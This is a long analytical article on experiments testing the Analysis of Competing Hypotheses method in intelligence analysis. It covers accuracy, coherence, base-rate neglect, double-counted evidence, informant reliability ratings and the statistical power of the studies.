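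Few of the untrained analysts made the mistake that the rule is supposed to correct. Of the 20 whose method was clear, 4 counted only supporting evidence. One trained analyst did the same, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

More worryingly, the trained analysts were less likely to use base rates. The size of each tribe appears near the beginning of the problem, and about half the untrained analysts used it, compared with only 3 of the trained analysts. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. None of the eight steps calls for base rates, so the most likely explanation is that analysts who were following the steps left out information they would otherwise have used.

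Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the ratings consistently across the clues, which is a poor result whatever the comparison. An inconsistent analyst might rate a likelihood of 25 percent as "inconsistent" in one row and "highly inconsistent" in another. ACH does not define the boundary between the two. Four of 9 untrained analysts were consistent, but the comparison is weak because it leaves out the 8 who added up the likelihood percentages or did something similar and so had no ratings to assign.

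Mandel and colleagues give an example in which three analysts agree about the evidence but would report three different conclusions because they draw the boundary in different places. The analysts agree that five items of evidence count against hypothesis A and that three stronger items count against B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst is quick to use −2 and gives it to all three items against B, for a total of −6, so A ranks higher. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, which produces a tie. The third uses −1 throughout, which gives B −3 and puts it ahead. (Mandel and colleagues state the first and third rankings the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect their argument.)

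Nine trained analysts gave final conclusions that didn't match their own revised matrices. Heuer allowed this, provided the analyst added whatever the matrix was missing. Otherwise a colleague who checks the matrix cannot reconstruct the reasoning.

The trained analysts also had to list future events to watch for, and 18 of them named at least one. Of their 68 suggestions, 22 would support the analyst's conclusion and 19 would count against it. The other 27 could do either, depending on the circumstances, so they would be little use as warnings.

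### Judging which clues were useful

The trained group did much better at one task, rating how useful each clue was. Mandel and colleagues compared each analyst's ratings with probability gain, which is how much a clue would be expected to improve a person's chance of naming the right tribe.

Someone who knows only the base rates should guess Dengo and will be right 45 percent of the time. Someone who also learns whether the man is under 40 should guess Dengo if he is and Bango if he isn't. That guess will be right 58.5 percent of the time, so age has a probability gain of 0.135. The same calculation for every clue gives these values:

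| Clues | Probability gain of each |
|---|---|
| Age, religion | 0.135 |
| Speaking Zimban, political affiliation | 0.113 |
| Speaking Zebin, education | 0.038 |
| Employment, social status | 0.005 |
| Social media, family size, clothing, skin colour | 0 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that an analyst's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with these values. The average was 0.68 in the trained group and 0.17 in the control group. This very large difference was by far the best result for ACH in the trial. Mandel and colleagues had predicted it, because rating each clue against every tribe makes an analyst notice whether the clue helps tell the tribes apart.

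Dhami and colleagues found something similar in the matrices. They compared the order in which 20 trained analysts ranked or kept the clues with an order based on a different measure of information. Agreement averaged 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only 11 of the 20 sorted the clues as instructed, while the other 9 just deleted some.

### How accurate the answers were

The trained analysts' better judgment of the clues did not lead to better answers. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the correct answer, Conda, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave a conclusion. Random guessing would have produced about 12 correct choices, compared with the 17 the analysts made.

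Only 1 of the 25 trained analysts put all four tribes in the right order, as did 2 of the 16 untrained analysts who gave a full ranking. Ties were a large part of the problem for the trained group: 20 of the 25 gave two or more tribes the same rank, compared with 3 of the 16 untrained analysts. The five-point scale probably contributed to the ties, as did the scoring rule for the few who followed it.

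Mandel and colleagues' main measure of accuracy was the mean absolute error. It is the average distance between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones, ignoring whether each answer was too high or too low. If an analyst gives Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo the probabilities a, b, c and d, then:

error = (|a − 0.08| + |b − 0.15| + |c − 0.46| + |d − 0.31|) ÷ 4

For example, an analyst who answers 0.40, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.60 is off by 0.32, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.29, an average of 0.25. A perfect set of answers would score zero.

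The trained group's average error was 0.26 and the control group's was 0.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.02 less error with ACH to 0.11 more, so the result is compatible with a slight benefit, no effect or considerable harm. Mandel and colleagues express the gap as a 62 percent chance that a randomly chosen trained analyst would be less accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one. They also warn that ACH can impede the quality of intelligence assessments. The warning may be right, but the trial's accuracy results are only weak evidence for it. They are much stronger evidence that ACH did not improve accuracy by a large amount.

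Both groups did badly. Mandel and colleagues point out that both groups beat a computer that chose four probabilities at random, but its average error of 0.33 is a very low standard. An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and gave every tribe a probability of 0.25 would have an error of 0.135, and one who repeated the base rates would have an error of 0.095. Even the absurd answer of zero for every tribe would give an error of 0.25, slightly lower than the trained group's average.

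The zero answers show that low numbers can improve a score on this measure regardless of how well they separate the tribes. An advocate of ACH could also object that the method is meant to rank hypotheses, not estimate probabilities. Mandel and colleagues therefore checked whether each analyst's probabilities put the tribes in roughly the right order. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relationship, the trained group averaged 0.29 and the control group 0.24. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

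Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had less chance of detecting a difference between the groups because neither group's answers were very informative about which tribe was more likely. They suggest that both groups' poor performance may matter more than the comparison. The analysts had accurate information in exact numbers, but most did not know how to combine it.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

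The man belongs to exactly one of the four tribes, so the four probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum averaged 1.77 in the trained group and 1.54 in the control group.

Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, the tendency to give the parts of a possibility more total probability than the whole. According to support theory, developed by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people judge how probable something is by comparing the support they can think of for it with the support for its alternative. Naming a specific possibility brings more support to mind than leaving it inside a broader category, so each part seems more probable when people judge it separately. In an earlier study by Mandel, students estimated the chance of a terrorist attack. When he asked separately about attacks by Al Qaeda and by anyone else, the two estimates added up to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism in general.

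The analysts' other answers fit this explanation. When they gave probabilities for just "hostile" (Acanda or Conda) and "friendly" (Bango or Dengo), the totals were close to 1:

| Average total, where 1 is correct | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Four tribes | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Hostile and friendly | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The analysts used the same scale correctly for "hostile" and "friendly" on the same page. This suggests that they didn't mean their four answers about the tribes only as a comparison, with 80 percent for one tribe and 40 for another meaning "twice as likely". They answered those four questions one after another, which usually makes people more coherent. Mandel and colleagues expect larger errors at work, where the connection between two judgments may be harder to see.

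The difference between 1.77 and 1.54 was not significant. The difference in how far the separate probabilities exceeded those for "hostile" and "friendly" was not significant either, although a gap that large would arise by chance only 8% of the time. The trial therefore gives no sign that ACH makes analysts more coherent, and some reason to suspect it makes them less so. Karvetski and Mandel later tested this again with 227 participants, whom they gave less reliable evidence to assess.

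Incoherence also explains much of the error. If four probabilities add up to 0.77 more than they should, their average error is at least 0.77 ÷ 4, or 0.19, however well the analyst has ordered the tribes. For an excess of 0.54, the minimum is about 0.14. The gap between these minimums is slightly larger than the gap in accuracy between the groups. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 1, the difference in error between the groups shrank to 0.01. Training in ACH seems to have had almost no effect on the relative sizes of the four probabilities.

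It is unclear why the trained group's totals were higher, if the difference is real. One reason may be that inconsistency scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an analyst who finds little evidence against three of the tribes can call all three likely without contradicting the matrix.

### Why judging the clues better did not help

Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH separates judging each clue from combining the clues. Working across the rows helps analysts see what each clue is worth but draws their attention away from the hypotheses. Analysts then combine the clues only by adding up the minuses, which discards much of what they have just learned.

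They support this with correlations within each group. Among the untrained analysts, those who judged the clues better also tended to have smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.42. Among the trained analysts, the correlation was only −0.10. Mandel and colleagues had not expected this difference and recommend trying to reproduce it. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because with about 25 people in each group, two correlations would differ by this much by chance roughly a quarter of the time. The trained analysts' judgments of the clues were also much more alike, which makes a link with accuracy harder to detect.

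Another difficulty for this explanation is that Dhami and colleagues found that only 5 of the 25 trained analysts relied on the minuses alone. The official rule therefore cannot have directly caused most of the wrong answers.

Counting evidence both for and against each tribe could have led the others to Conda. Suppose an analyst scores a likelihood of 0.90 as +2, 0.75 or 0.60 as +1, 0.50 as 0, 0.40 or 0.25 as −1, and 0.10 as −2. Conda then totals 0, Acanda −2, and Bango and Dengo −4 each. But if the analyst treats 0.60 and 0.40 as neutral, Acanda, Conda and Dengo tie at −2. The totals are so close that a few careless ratings can change the answer, and 24 of the 25 trained analysts rated the clues inconsistently.

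Dhami and colleagues found that consistent analysts were more often right. Across both groups, 4 of the 5 analysts whose clue ratings were consistent chose Conda, compared with 9 of the 29 whose ratings were not. Analysts who combined their ratings in the same way for every tribe also did better, with 12 of 31 correct, compared with 2 of 9 among the rest. The article reports both differences as significant, but it uses McNemar's test, which is for paired observations, and these are separate groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits separate groups, gives p-values of about 0.06 and 0.45. The first result is suggestive, though it depends on five people, and the second could easily be chance.

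Ignoring the base rates would also have reduced accuracy. An analyst who correctly adds up the 12 likelihoods for each tribe gets 5.7 for both Acanda and Conda, 5.3 for Dengo and 5.2 for Bango, and needs the base rates to choose between the first two. Yet the untrained analysts used base rates far more often than the trained ones and were no better at choosing the tribe. An analyst who gave base rates too much weight would have chosen Dengo, the largest tribe.

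The way Mandel and colleagues measured usefulness may also explain part of the puzzle. They used probability gain, which is calculated for each clue as if it were the only one. Clothing has a gain of zero because, on its own, it never makes another tribe a better guess than Dengo. If the man wears traditional clothing, Conda becomes only as likely as Dengo. An analyst could therefore rate every clue exactly in line with its probability gain and still dismiss clothing and skin colour, the two clues that together make Conda more likely than Dengo.

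Researchers could apply one scoring rule that includes base rates to the 25 trained analysts' original ratings and count how often Conda comes first. If Conda comes first for many more than 9 of the 25, the analysts understood the evidence but combined it badly, and a better rule or a calculator might help them. Otherwise, the ratings themselves were at fault.

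## Experiments with repeated and unreliable evidence

The clues about the man from Zuma were accurate and came with exact percentages, but analysts seldom have evidence that good. Part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003 came from an informant code-named Curveball, who made up his account of working as a chemical engineer on Iraqi biological weapons. The same report can also reach an analyst several times by different routes. Two experiments published in 2020 tested ACH on these problems. The first included two clues that carried the same information, and the second included informants of doubtful reliability.

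### Two clues that are really one

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem and with a control group. The sample was 147 Canadian citizens, according to a reader's notes on Hypothes.is. Participants played the part of analysts in a single case and judged the probabilities of three hypotheses, exactly one of which had to be true. The ACH users gave their probabilities before and after using the method. As in the UK trial, the evidence consisted of exact figures that participants could assume were accurate, so the experimenters could calculate the right answer.

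The Bayesian method was a "factorized" version of Bayes' theorem, split into parts that a person can work through in turn. Neither method made people's answers more accurate, although statistical corrections to the answers did. ACH also made their probabilities less coherent. There were only weak signs of this in the UK trial, so this experiment is better evidence of harm.

Counting the same clue twice can make a conclusion look much stronger than it is. Suppose a bomb has gone off and three groups, A, B and C, are equally likely to have planted it. A laboratory finds traces of fertiliser, which A uses in 80 percent of its bombs and the other two use in 40 percent of theirs. The probability that A planted the bomb is then:

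0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 50 percent

The police now issue a statement that repeats the laboratory's finding. It adds nothing, but an analyst who treats it as a separate clue will multiply by the same likelihoods again:

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 67 percent

A third copy would bring the figure to 80 percent and a fifth to 94 percent, all from one laboratory test.

Repetition can also change which hypothesis comes first. Suppose investigators learn that a mobile phone set off the bomb, as in 60 percent of B's attacks and 20 percent of the others'. These are the probabilities with both clues:

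| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser counted once | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Fertiliser counted twice | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

An ACH score has the same fault. If the analyst gives −1 to every likelihood of 40 percent or less, A and B tie at −1 when the fertiliser has one row. If the police statement gets its own row, B drops to −2 and A ranks first, although B is more likely to be the culprit.

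According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH users in the first experiment tended to make this mistake, rating two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. The tendency became stronger when the experimenters made the repetition more obvious. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH encourages people who see that the second row looks like the first to give it the same ratings, rather than discount the second clue.

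ACH seems to require participants to copy the ratings. The police statement fits each hypothesis as well as the laboratory report does, so two identical rows are correct if the analyst considers each row separately. The error comes when the analyst adds them up, and none of the eight steps includes a check for overlap first. Removing clues that don't separate the hypotheses doesn't help, because a copy of a diagnostic clue looks as diagnostic as the original.

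The Bayesian method did not solve the problem either. Bayes' theorem can allow for the overlap, but only if the user notices it. Anyone who multiplies the separate likelihoods will get 67 percent in the bomb example, whether or not they use a matrix.

People also overlook repetition when they are not using either method. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the agreement came from one primary source as when it came from several independent ones. ACH therefore probably did not create the habit, but the response to more obvious repetition suggests that ACH can strengthen it.

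People do not always show this habit. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, online participants judged visual displays in which the observations were correlated in pairs. With minimal training, they adjusted to unannounced changes in the correlation from one trial to the next. But they had a long run of similar displays to learn from, which an analyst comparing two written reports about one event lacks.

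### Six suspects and their informants

In the second experiment, Karvetski and Mandel recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees through an online survey company and randomly assigned them to use ACH or to work without a method. Participants imagined they were helping the police decide whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. Every case file contained a background check and statements from two informants, and the three items never all supported the same conclusion.

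The background check said that one of the two answers was "likely" or "highly likely". The informants had ratings from a system that NATO uses, in which a letter stands for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. Before seeing any cases, participants said what probability they attached to each term. On average they took "likely" to mean 68 percent and "highly likely" to mean 77 percent. For the informants, their averages can be compared with those of 82 intelligence experts in unpublished research that Karvetski and Mandel cite:

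| Rating | Meaning | Participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Completely reliable source, completely credible information | 83% | 93% |
| C3 | Fairly reliable source, possibly true information | 59% | 61% |
| F3 | Source of unknown reliability, possibly true information | 44% | 53% |

With these numbers, the experimenters could work out what each participant ought to conclude. Their own example uses a participant who takes "likely" to mean 0.75, F3 to mean 0.55 and A1 to mean 0.95. The background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist, which sets the base rate for that hypothesis at 0.75. An F3 informant agrees. If the suspect is a street artist, the informant would say so with probability 0.55, and if he is a gang member, the informant would wrongly call him a street artist with probability 0.45. The probability of street artist becomes:

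(0.55 × 0.75) ÷ (0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25) = 0.786

An A1 informant then says that the suspect is in a gang. That statement has a probability of only 0.05 if he is a street artist and 0.95 if he is a gang member:

(0.05 × 0.786) ÷ (0.05 × 0.786 + 0.95 × 0.214) = 0.162

The probability that he is a gang member is therefore 0.838. The excellent informant outweighs the background check and the poor informant together, because the excellent informant changes the odds by a factor of 19 and the poor one by a factor of 1.2. Gang member also ranks first under ACH, with a score of −2.5 compared with −4 for street artist.

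### Why coherence had to stand in for accuracy

The figure of 0.838 is correct only for someone who reads the ratings that way. Another participant might agree about everything else but think that an A1 informant is right 70 percent of the time. The same calculation then gives a 61 percent chance that the suspect is a street artist. Neither participant has made a mistake, because "completely reliable" has no official percentage and there is no real suspect whose identity could settle the matter. Because the experimenters used realistic evidence, they had no single correct answer to check responses against.

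Karvetski and Mandel instead measured coherence, that is, whether each person's answers agreed with one another and with what that person had said the terms meant. They defend this as indirect evidence about accuracy, since other research has found that more coherent forecasters also tend to be more accurate. That is reasonable, but coherence does not guarantee accuracy. A method could in principle improve how people interpret informants without making their probabilities more coherent, and the experiment could not have detected that benefit.

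### How the two groups compared

In the easiest test, participants classified the suspect as a gang member or a street artist right after giving their two probabilities. Their choice was consistent with their probabilities in only 74 percent of cases on average, even though the experimenters counted either choice as consistent if the probabilities were equal. ACH made no significant difference.

It also did not help people make the two probabilities add up to 1. The average total was 1.13 in the pair of cases with the weakest evidence overall, 1.18 in the middle pair and 1.21 in the pair with the strongest. Apparently, when both hypotheses had good evidence, participants judged both probable and did not lower one probability as they raised the other. Analysts in the UK trial had kept their totals close to 1 when they judged just two possibilities, so this form of the unpacking effect depends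 on the task or on the people doing it.

The experimenters next compared the participants' answers with Bayes' theorem. In the worked example, the participant answers 0.70 for gang member and 0.40 for street artist. The first answer is 0.138 too low and the second 0.238 too high, an average gap of 0.188. In the experiment itself, the average gap was 0.31, and participants favoured the hypothesis that was more probable under Bayes' theorem in about 65 percent of cases. The ACH users were not significantly better or worse on either measure.

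Participants in both groups also stayed too close to 50 percent. After the experimenters scaled each pair of answers to add up to 1, the participants' answers were 0.13 away from 0.5 on average, whereas the Bayesian answers were 0.33 away. Psychologists call this conservatism, meaning that people change their minds less than the evidence warrants.

Some of this conservatism may come from the way the experimenters calculated the Bayesian answers. Almost a third of participants gave at least one term a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which the experimenters changed to 0.0001 or 0.9999 so that the formula would work. To match the Bayesian answer, someone who loosely said that a completely reliable informant is right 100 percent of the time would then have to be almost certain of whatever that informant claimed. The low average for F3 informants raises a similar doubt. A participant who entered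 0.20 probably meant "I wouldn't rely on this person", but in the formula it means that the informant is wrong four times out of five, which would make his statement good evidence for the opposite. These problems affect both groups, so they cast more doubt on the estimates of how badly people reasoned than on the results about whether ACH helped.

### The same evidence with the labels switched

The six cases were three cases and their mirror images. In the mirror image of the worked example, the background check and the F3 informant pointed to a gang member and the A1 informant to a street artist. A consistent person would give the same two probabilities in both cases, with the labels switched. Someone might instead give gang member 0.70 and street artist 0.40 in the worked example, then street artist 0.60 and gang member 0.45 in its mirror image. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, an average of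 0.075.

The average gap was 0.22 among ACH users and 0.18 in the control group. If ACH made no difference, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time (p = 0.051). The effect is small, and it was one of several comparisons, any of which might have produced a result like this by chance, so it is weak evidence that ACH makes people less consistent.

It is more of a problem for the claim that ACH makes its users more consistent. A fixed procedure should arguably at least give the same answer to the same evidence, and Karvetski and Mandel note that intelligence agencies widely assume that structured techniques do. They suggest that the steps of ACH may introduce variation. For each suspect, an ACH user had to choose three ratings for credibility, three for relevance and six for consistency, and then add up two columns. A control participant only had to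 read the file and move two sliders. Rating an informant's credibility "medium" in one case and "low" in its mirror image was enough to change the ACH score, and nobody had defined what "consistent" meant.

### Giving weight to worthless evidence

If a participant thinks an informant is right half the time, the informant's statement doesn't help decide between the two hypotheses, so it should get the same rating under both. Equal ratings are also the only way to keep the statement from affecting the result in ACH, because the software's weights never fall to zero.

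To see whether ACH users did this, the experimenters subtracted one hypothesis's score from the other's for each item of evidence. In the worked example, the background check scored −2 for gang member and 0 for street artist, so it favoured street artist by 2 points. They then fitted a straight line relating these differences to how reliable each participant had said that kind of evidence was. On that line, evidence with a reliability of 50 percent, which is worthless, still favoured the hypothesis it pointed to by 0.233 points. That is about 32 percent of the 0.735 points for evidence with a reliability of 100 percent.

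At that rate, three worthless informants on one side (0.70 points) almost cancel a perfect informant on the other (0.735 points). Karvetski and Mandel had expected something like this from research on the wording of statements. "There is a 50 percent chance that he is a gang member" means the same as "there is a 50 percent chance that he is a street artist", but people tend to give more weight to the possibility the speaker mentions.

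The 32 percent is high partly because perfect evidence got so little weight. A participant could have given an excellent informant 4 points, but the line puts the average for perfect evidence below 1. The reliability participants had stated beforehand explained only about 5 percent of the variation in their ratings. Many seem to have lost track of their earlier judgments or misunderstood the scale, so the exact percentage may not apply to careful users. The finding that worthless evidence counted for something is better supported, because it held when the experimenters changed the scoring to give points for consistent evidence, which put the figure at about 30 percent.

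Only the ACH users filled in a matrix, so the experiment can't show whether the control group gave worthless evidence as much weight. Cheikes and colleagues found a similar mistake with irrelevant evidence in both of their groups, so ACH may reveal the mistake rather than cause it. But ACH's advocates say the matrix helps analysts recognise evidence that is not diagnostic, and the ACH users in this experiment still counted it.

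### Members of the public and a short lesson

The second experiment did not require participants to be intelligence analysts. The ACH group saw a one-slide overview and received further instructions during the task. They did not come up with the hypotheses, look for evidence or test how much their conclusion depended on a single item. The experiment therefore tested ACH's rating and scoring steps as used by beginners. It involved only two hypotheses and three items of evidence, few enough to keep in mind without a table, whereas Heuer designed the matrix for problems too large to keep in mind.

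Some participants may also have paid little attention. The task came in the middle of a longer online survey, and it is otherwise hard to explain why so many people chose the hypothesis they had just called less probable. Careless answers would make any real effect of ACH, including a harmful one, harder to detect. The number of participants partly makes up for this. If the two groups were about the same size, the experiment had roughly a 96 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a far better chance than Whitesmith's much smaller experiment had.

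Short lessons can work, which weakens one possible defence of ACH, that nobody should expect much from a few minutes of instruction. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts similar sets of problems before and immediately after brief training in how to organise the information. Their probabilities became more coherent, and the share who chose the more probable answer on all eight problems rose from 53 to 83 percent.

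That comparison is not quite fair to ACH, because Mandel taught analysts the kind of calculation on which he then tested them, and he did not check whether they remembered it later. Still, it suggests that the content of a lesson matters as well as its length. Mandel's training used diagrams that divide a number of cases into groups, much like the table of 100 past crises, so the probabilities have to add up. An ACH matrix does not require them to add up, however much analysts practice with it.

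Only one of the 25 UK analysts rated the clues consistently after half a day of training, though more training might make the ratings steadier. Karvetski and Mandel raise the possibility that ACH harms the work of the best analysts most, by drawing their attention from the problem to the procedure, and helps the weakest somewhat. If so, beginners were a good group to test for a benefit, but they showed none.

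## What the null results do and do not show

The experiment that ACH's supporters have most reason to cite is one of the oldest, a study of analysts at the intelligence centres that serve America's regional military commands. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, conducted it, and the Joint Military Intelligence College published it in January 2000. Folker wanted to settle whether analysis is an art or a science. He argued that agencies should select the analysts with the best records and make them experts in a field if analysis is an art, but train analysts to choose and use suitable methods if it is a science.

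Folker gave analysts two problems with known answers and compared those who used a modified form of ACH with those who relied on intuition. Artner and colleagues report that the structured method markedly improved accuracy on one problem and had little effect on the other. Supporters have sometimes left out the second finding. The Federation of American Scientists (2006), a policy research group, mentioned only that Folker had found "significant advantages".

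### A Czech repeat of Folker's experiment

Vojtek (2019), in *Experiment využití strukturovaných technik ve zpravodajské analýze*, reused Folker's two problems at the Czech Republic's University of Defence. He randomly divided 32 people, most of them analysts on intelligence courses, into two groups of 16. One group had an hour's lesson in "hypothesis testing", a method closely related to ACH in which the analyst lists the hypotheses and judges how consistent each item of evidence is with each one. The other group worked by intuition.

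The first problem used a disguised version of what German intelligence knew before the Normandy landings, and participants had an hour to say where the attack would come. The second drew on North Korea's peace overtures in the 1970s, and participants had half an hour to decide whether the government was being sincere, practising deception or repeating its usual rhetoric. The experiment was unusual in not giving participants a list of hypotheses.

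The trained group gave two more correct answers to the first problem and also did better on the second. Vojtek calls the second improvement statistically significant, but his test statistic was 1.247, and it had to exceed 3.841 to be significant at the 5 percent level. A statistic of 1.247 corresponds to a lead of three correct answers, either 7 to 4 or 12 to 9, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

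Vojtek also set up the test backwards. He made "structured methods improve analysis" the hypothesis to be rejected and counted the failure to reject it as support. With so few people, he could have used the same approach to "support" the claim that structured methods make no difference.

Vojtek described the intuitive group as tending to reach a working conclusion, reread the problem for evidence to support it and ignore what contradicted it, which is the habit Heuer set out to correct. The trained group went through all the evidence before answering. The first problem involved deception, and some of the intuitive group then assumed deception in the second, while the trained group apparently did not. These are impressions from watching and talking to participants, and Vojtek knew which group each person was in, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

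Scoring answers against what happened in history can also count good analysis as wrong. The Allies worked hard to make the Germans expect the landings elsewhere, so an analyst could weigh the available evidence well and still get the Normandy problem wrong.

### Coulthart's favourable review

Supporters can also cite Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of the research on 12 structured techniques. He judged that ACH works and that the evidence for it is highly credible. His earlier dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, used a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the favoured view.

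Mandel and colleagues reject the 2017 verdict. They object that the experiments on ACH were small, that some had no control group or an unsuitable one, and that almost none measured accuracy. The results were also mixed at best, since the Iowa experiment found a benefit only among non-analysts.

They are right about ACH as a whole. Only a handful of experiments had tested it by 2017, so a review that drew on thousands of studies probably relied mostly on research into the separate parts of ACH. Evidence that one part works does not show that the eight steps work together. The dissertation also found that weighting the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. That finding supports Heuer's advice to concentrate on diagnostic evidence but counts against his rule of ranking hypotheses by the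 contrary evidence alone. Coulthart also wrote before the UK trial and the experiments of 2019 and 2020.

### Having the right hypothesis on the list

In a 2010 email that Mandel and Tetlock quote, Heuer appealed to common sense to defend two claims. The first was that assessing the inconsistency of the evidence generally improves analysis. The second was that an analyst does better by starting with a set of hypotheses than by weighing the pros and cons of just one. Most of the experiments bear only on the first, because the experimenters gave both groups the same hypotheses.

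The distinction matters because an analyst who chooses from a list can be right only if the true hypothesis is on it:

P(right answer) = P(truth is on the list) × P(analyst chooses it, given that it is on the list)

In the Zuma task, everyone had the true hypothesis on their list, since the instructions named all four tribes. A trial like that can detect harm from ACH's scoring but cannot detect any benefit from a better list. That benefit could outweigh the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts working in their own way list the true hypothesis 70 percent of the time and choose it in half of those cases, so they are right 35 percent of the time. If ACH led them to list it 80 percent of the time and changed nothing else, they would be right 40 percent of the time. Even if Heuer's scoring rule also made them choose it in only 45 percent of the cases where they had listed it, they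 would still be right more often than before, 36 percent of the time.

Mandel and colleagues and Dhami and colleagues anticipate the objection that their task was too neat. Real evidence may be unreliable, ambiguous, deliberately misleading or missing, and analysts work under time pressure. The researchers see no reason why a method that fails with clear evidence should succeed with unclear evidence, and they suspect it would do worse.

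This is a strong reply where scoring is concerned. Heuer's rule leaves out base rates and supporting evidence however clear or murky the evidence is, and doubtful sources give the analyst more ratings to get wrong. The two experiments published in 2020 added repeated clues and unreliable informants, and ACH didn't help with either. A defender can make two reasonable points. Exact percentages may put ACH at an unusual disadvantage, because turning them into five ratings discards information that a vague report wouldn't contain. And a matrix should be most useful when there is too much evidence to remember, whereas the Zuma clues fitted in a small table. The Iowa experiment is partial evidence against the second point, since its participants read 60 items over four rounds and ACH still had no clear overall effect on bias.

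The reply is weak when applied to generating hypotheses. Thinking of an explanation that nobody has mentioned is a different task from choosing among four named tribes, so failure at one is little evidence of failure at the other. No scoring rule could have ranked the hypothesis that analysts left out before India's 1998 nuclear test.

There is also little evidence that ACH helps people think of more hypotheses. The engineers whom Kretz and colleagues studied did not consistently think of more with ACH than with other techniques. In Vojtek's experiment, most of the trained group had trouble identifying all six possibilities that the Normandy problem called for. An hour's lesson may have been too short, though. If a larger experiment did find a benefit, it would support the first of Heuer's eight steps. An agency could then ask its analysts to list alternatives with colleagues and drop the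 scoring.

### Short lessons and skipped steps

Another defence of ACH is that the experiments tested people who barely knew it. The UK analysts had half a day of training, the Canadian volunteers in the graffiti experiment saw a one-slide overview, and only about a third of the law students in the ACH group reported using the matrix. Perhaps people who had mastered the method would have done better.

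Medical researchers face the same problem when patients do not take their pills. A trial can still show the effect of prescribing the drug, even if it can't show the effect of taking it. For an agency deciding whether to teach ACH, the effect of teaching it is more useful to know, because its own analysts will skip steps too. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, a third said they never used structured techniques. Analysts with more training in the techniques were more likely to use them, as were those who thought more highly of them. Time pressure made no detectable difference, although nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow.

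The defence also assumes that the skipped steps would have helped. Sensitivity testing, which 10 of the 25 trained UK analysts left out, plausibly would have. But it is implausible that following the scoring rule exactly would have helped, because it would have left several tribes tied.

### Working in groups and leaving a record

Nearly all the experiments tested people working alone, but Heuer recommended ACH partly to help colleagues find out why they disagree. According to the National Research Council, structured techniques aim to improve teamwork and document reasoning as well as to limit bias. Dhami and colleagues concede that ACH's value to groups has hardly been studied. They cite one experiment on the subject, by Convertino and colleagues, which had no comparison group working without ACH.

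Coulthart's dissertation found that working face to face makes people less creative, but that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis. This indirectly suggests having colleagues list hypotheses and rate the evidence separately, then meet to argue about the cells where their ratings differ. The matrix suits this approach well, though nobody in these experiments tried it.

The case for the matrix as a record doesn't depend on whether it makes analysts more accurate. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends the method to analysts who want to leave an "audit trail" on a controversial question. In the UK trial, 16 of the 25 analysts in each group scored the evidence in a way that researchers could check and that supported their conclusion. The other nine trained analysts reached a conclusion that their own matrix didn't imply, while the other nine untrained analysts hadn't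 scored the evidence in a way that anyone could check. The trained group did worse only if those nine untrained analysts are left out of the comparison.

The nine mismatches in the trained group arguably support using the matrix, because a supervisor could have spotted them and asked for an explanation. But only one trained analyst rated the clues consistently, so a supervisor could follow the arithmetic without learning why one cell held a −1 and another a −2. Researchers could test whether the record is useful by planting errors in some analyses and seeing whether reviewers catch more of them when they have the matrix. Until then, the audit trail is a reasonable argument for keeping a table of the evidence, and a weaker one for scoring it Heuer's way.

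In Mandel and Dhami's trial, the untrained analysts were slightly more accurate than those trained in ACH. That difference could have been chance, so the trial does not establish that ACH does harm. Mandel and Dhami, who worked with trainers in intelligence agencies for several years, repeatedly heard some officials argue that ACH must at least be better than nothing, and they cite this result in reply. The untrained analysts did more than nothing, since most of them drew a table and about half used the base rates without being told to. Training also takes time that an agency could spend on something else.

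### How large a benefit could the experiments have missed?

A difference that is not statistically significant may mean that a method does nothing, or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will find a significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Experiments with small groups have lower power because chance differences between the groups tend to be larger. For example, if a few unusually able analysts are assigned by chance to the control group, they can hide a real benefit.

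Researchers often measure the size of a benefit in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. The table shows the chance of detecting three sizes of benefit when comparing the averages of two equal groups. The groups of 12, 25 and 113 people are about the size of those in the Iowa experiment, the UK trial and the graffiti experiment, respectively.

| True benefit, in standard deviations | Chance that a random ACH user beats a random non-user | 12 per group | 25 per group | 113 per group |
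|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (large) | 71% | 47% | 79% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 (medium) | 64% | 22% | 41% | 96% |
| 0.2 (small) | 56% | 8% | 11% | 32% |

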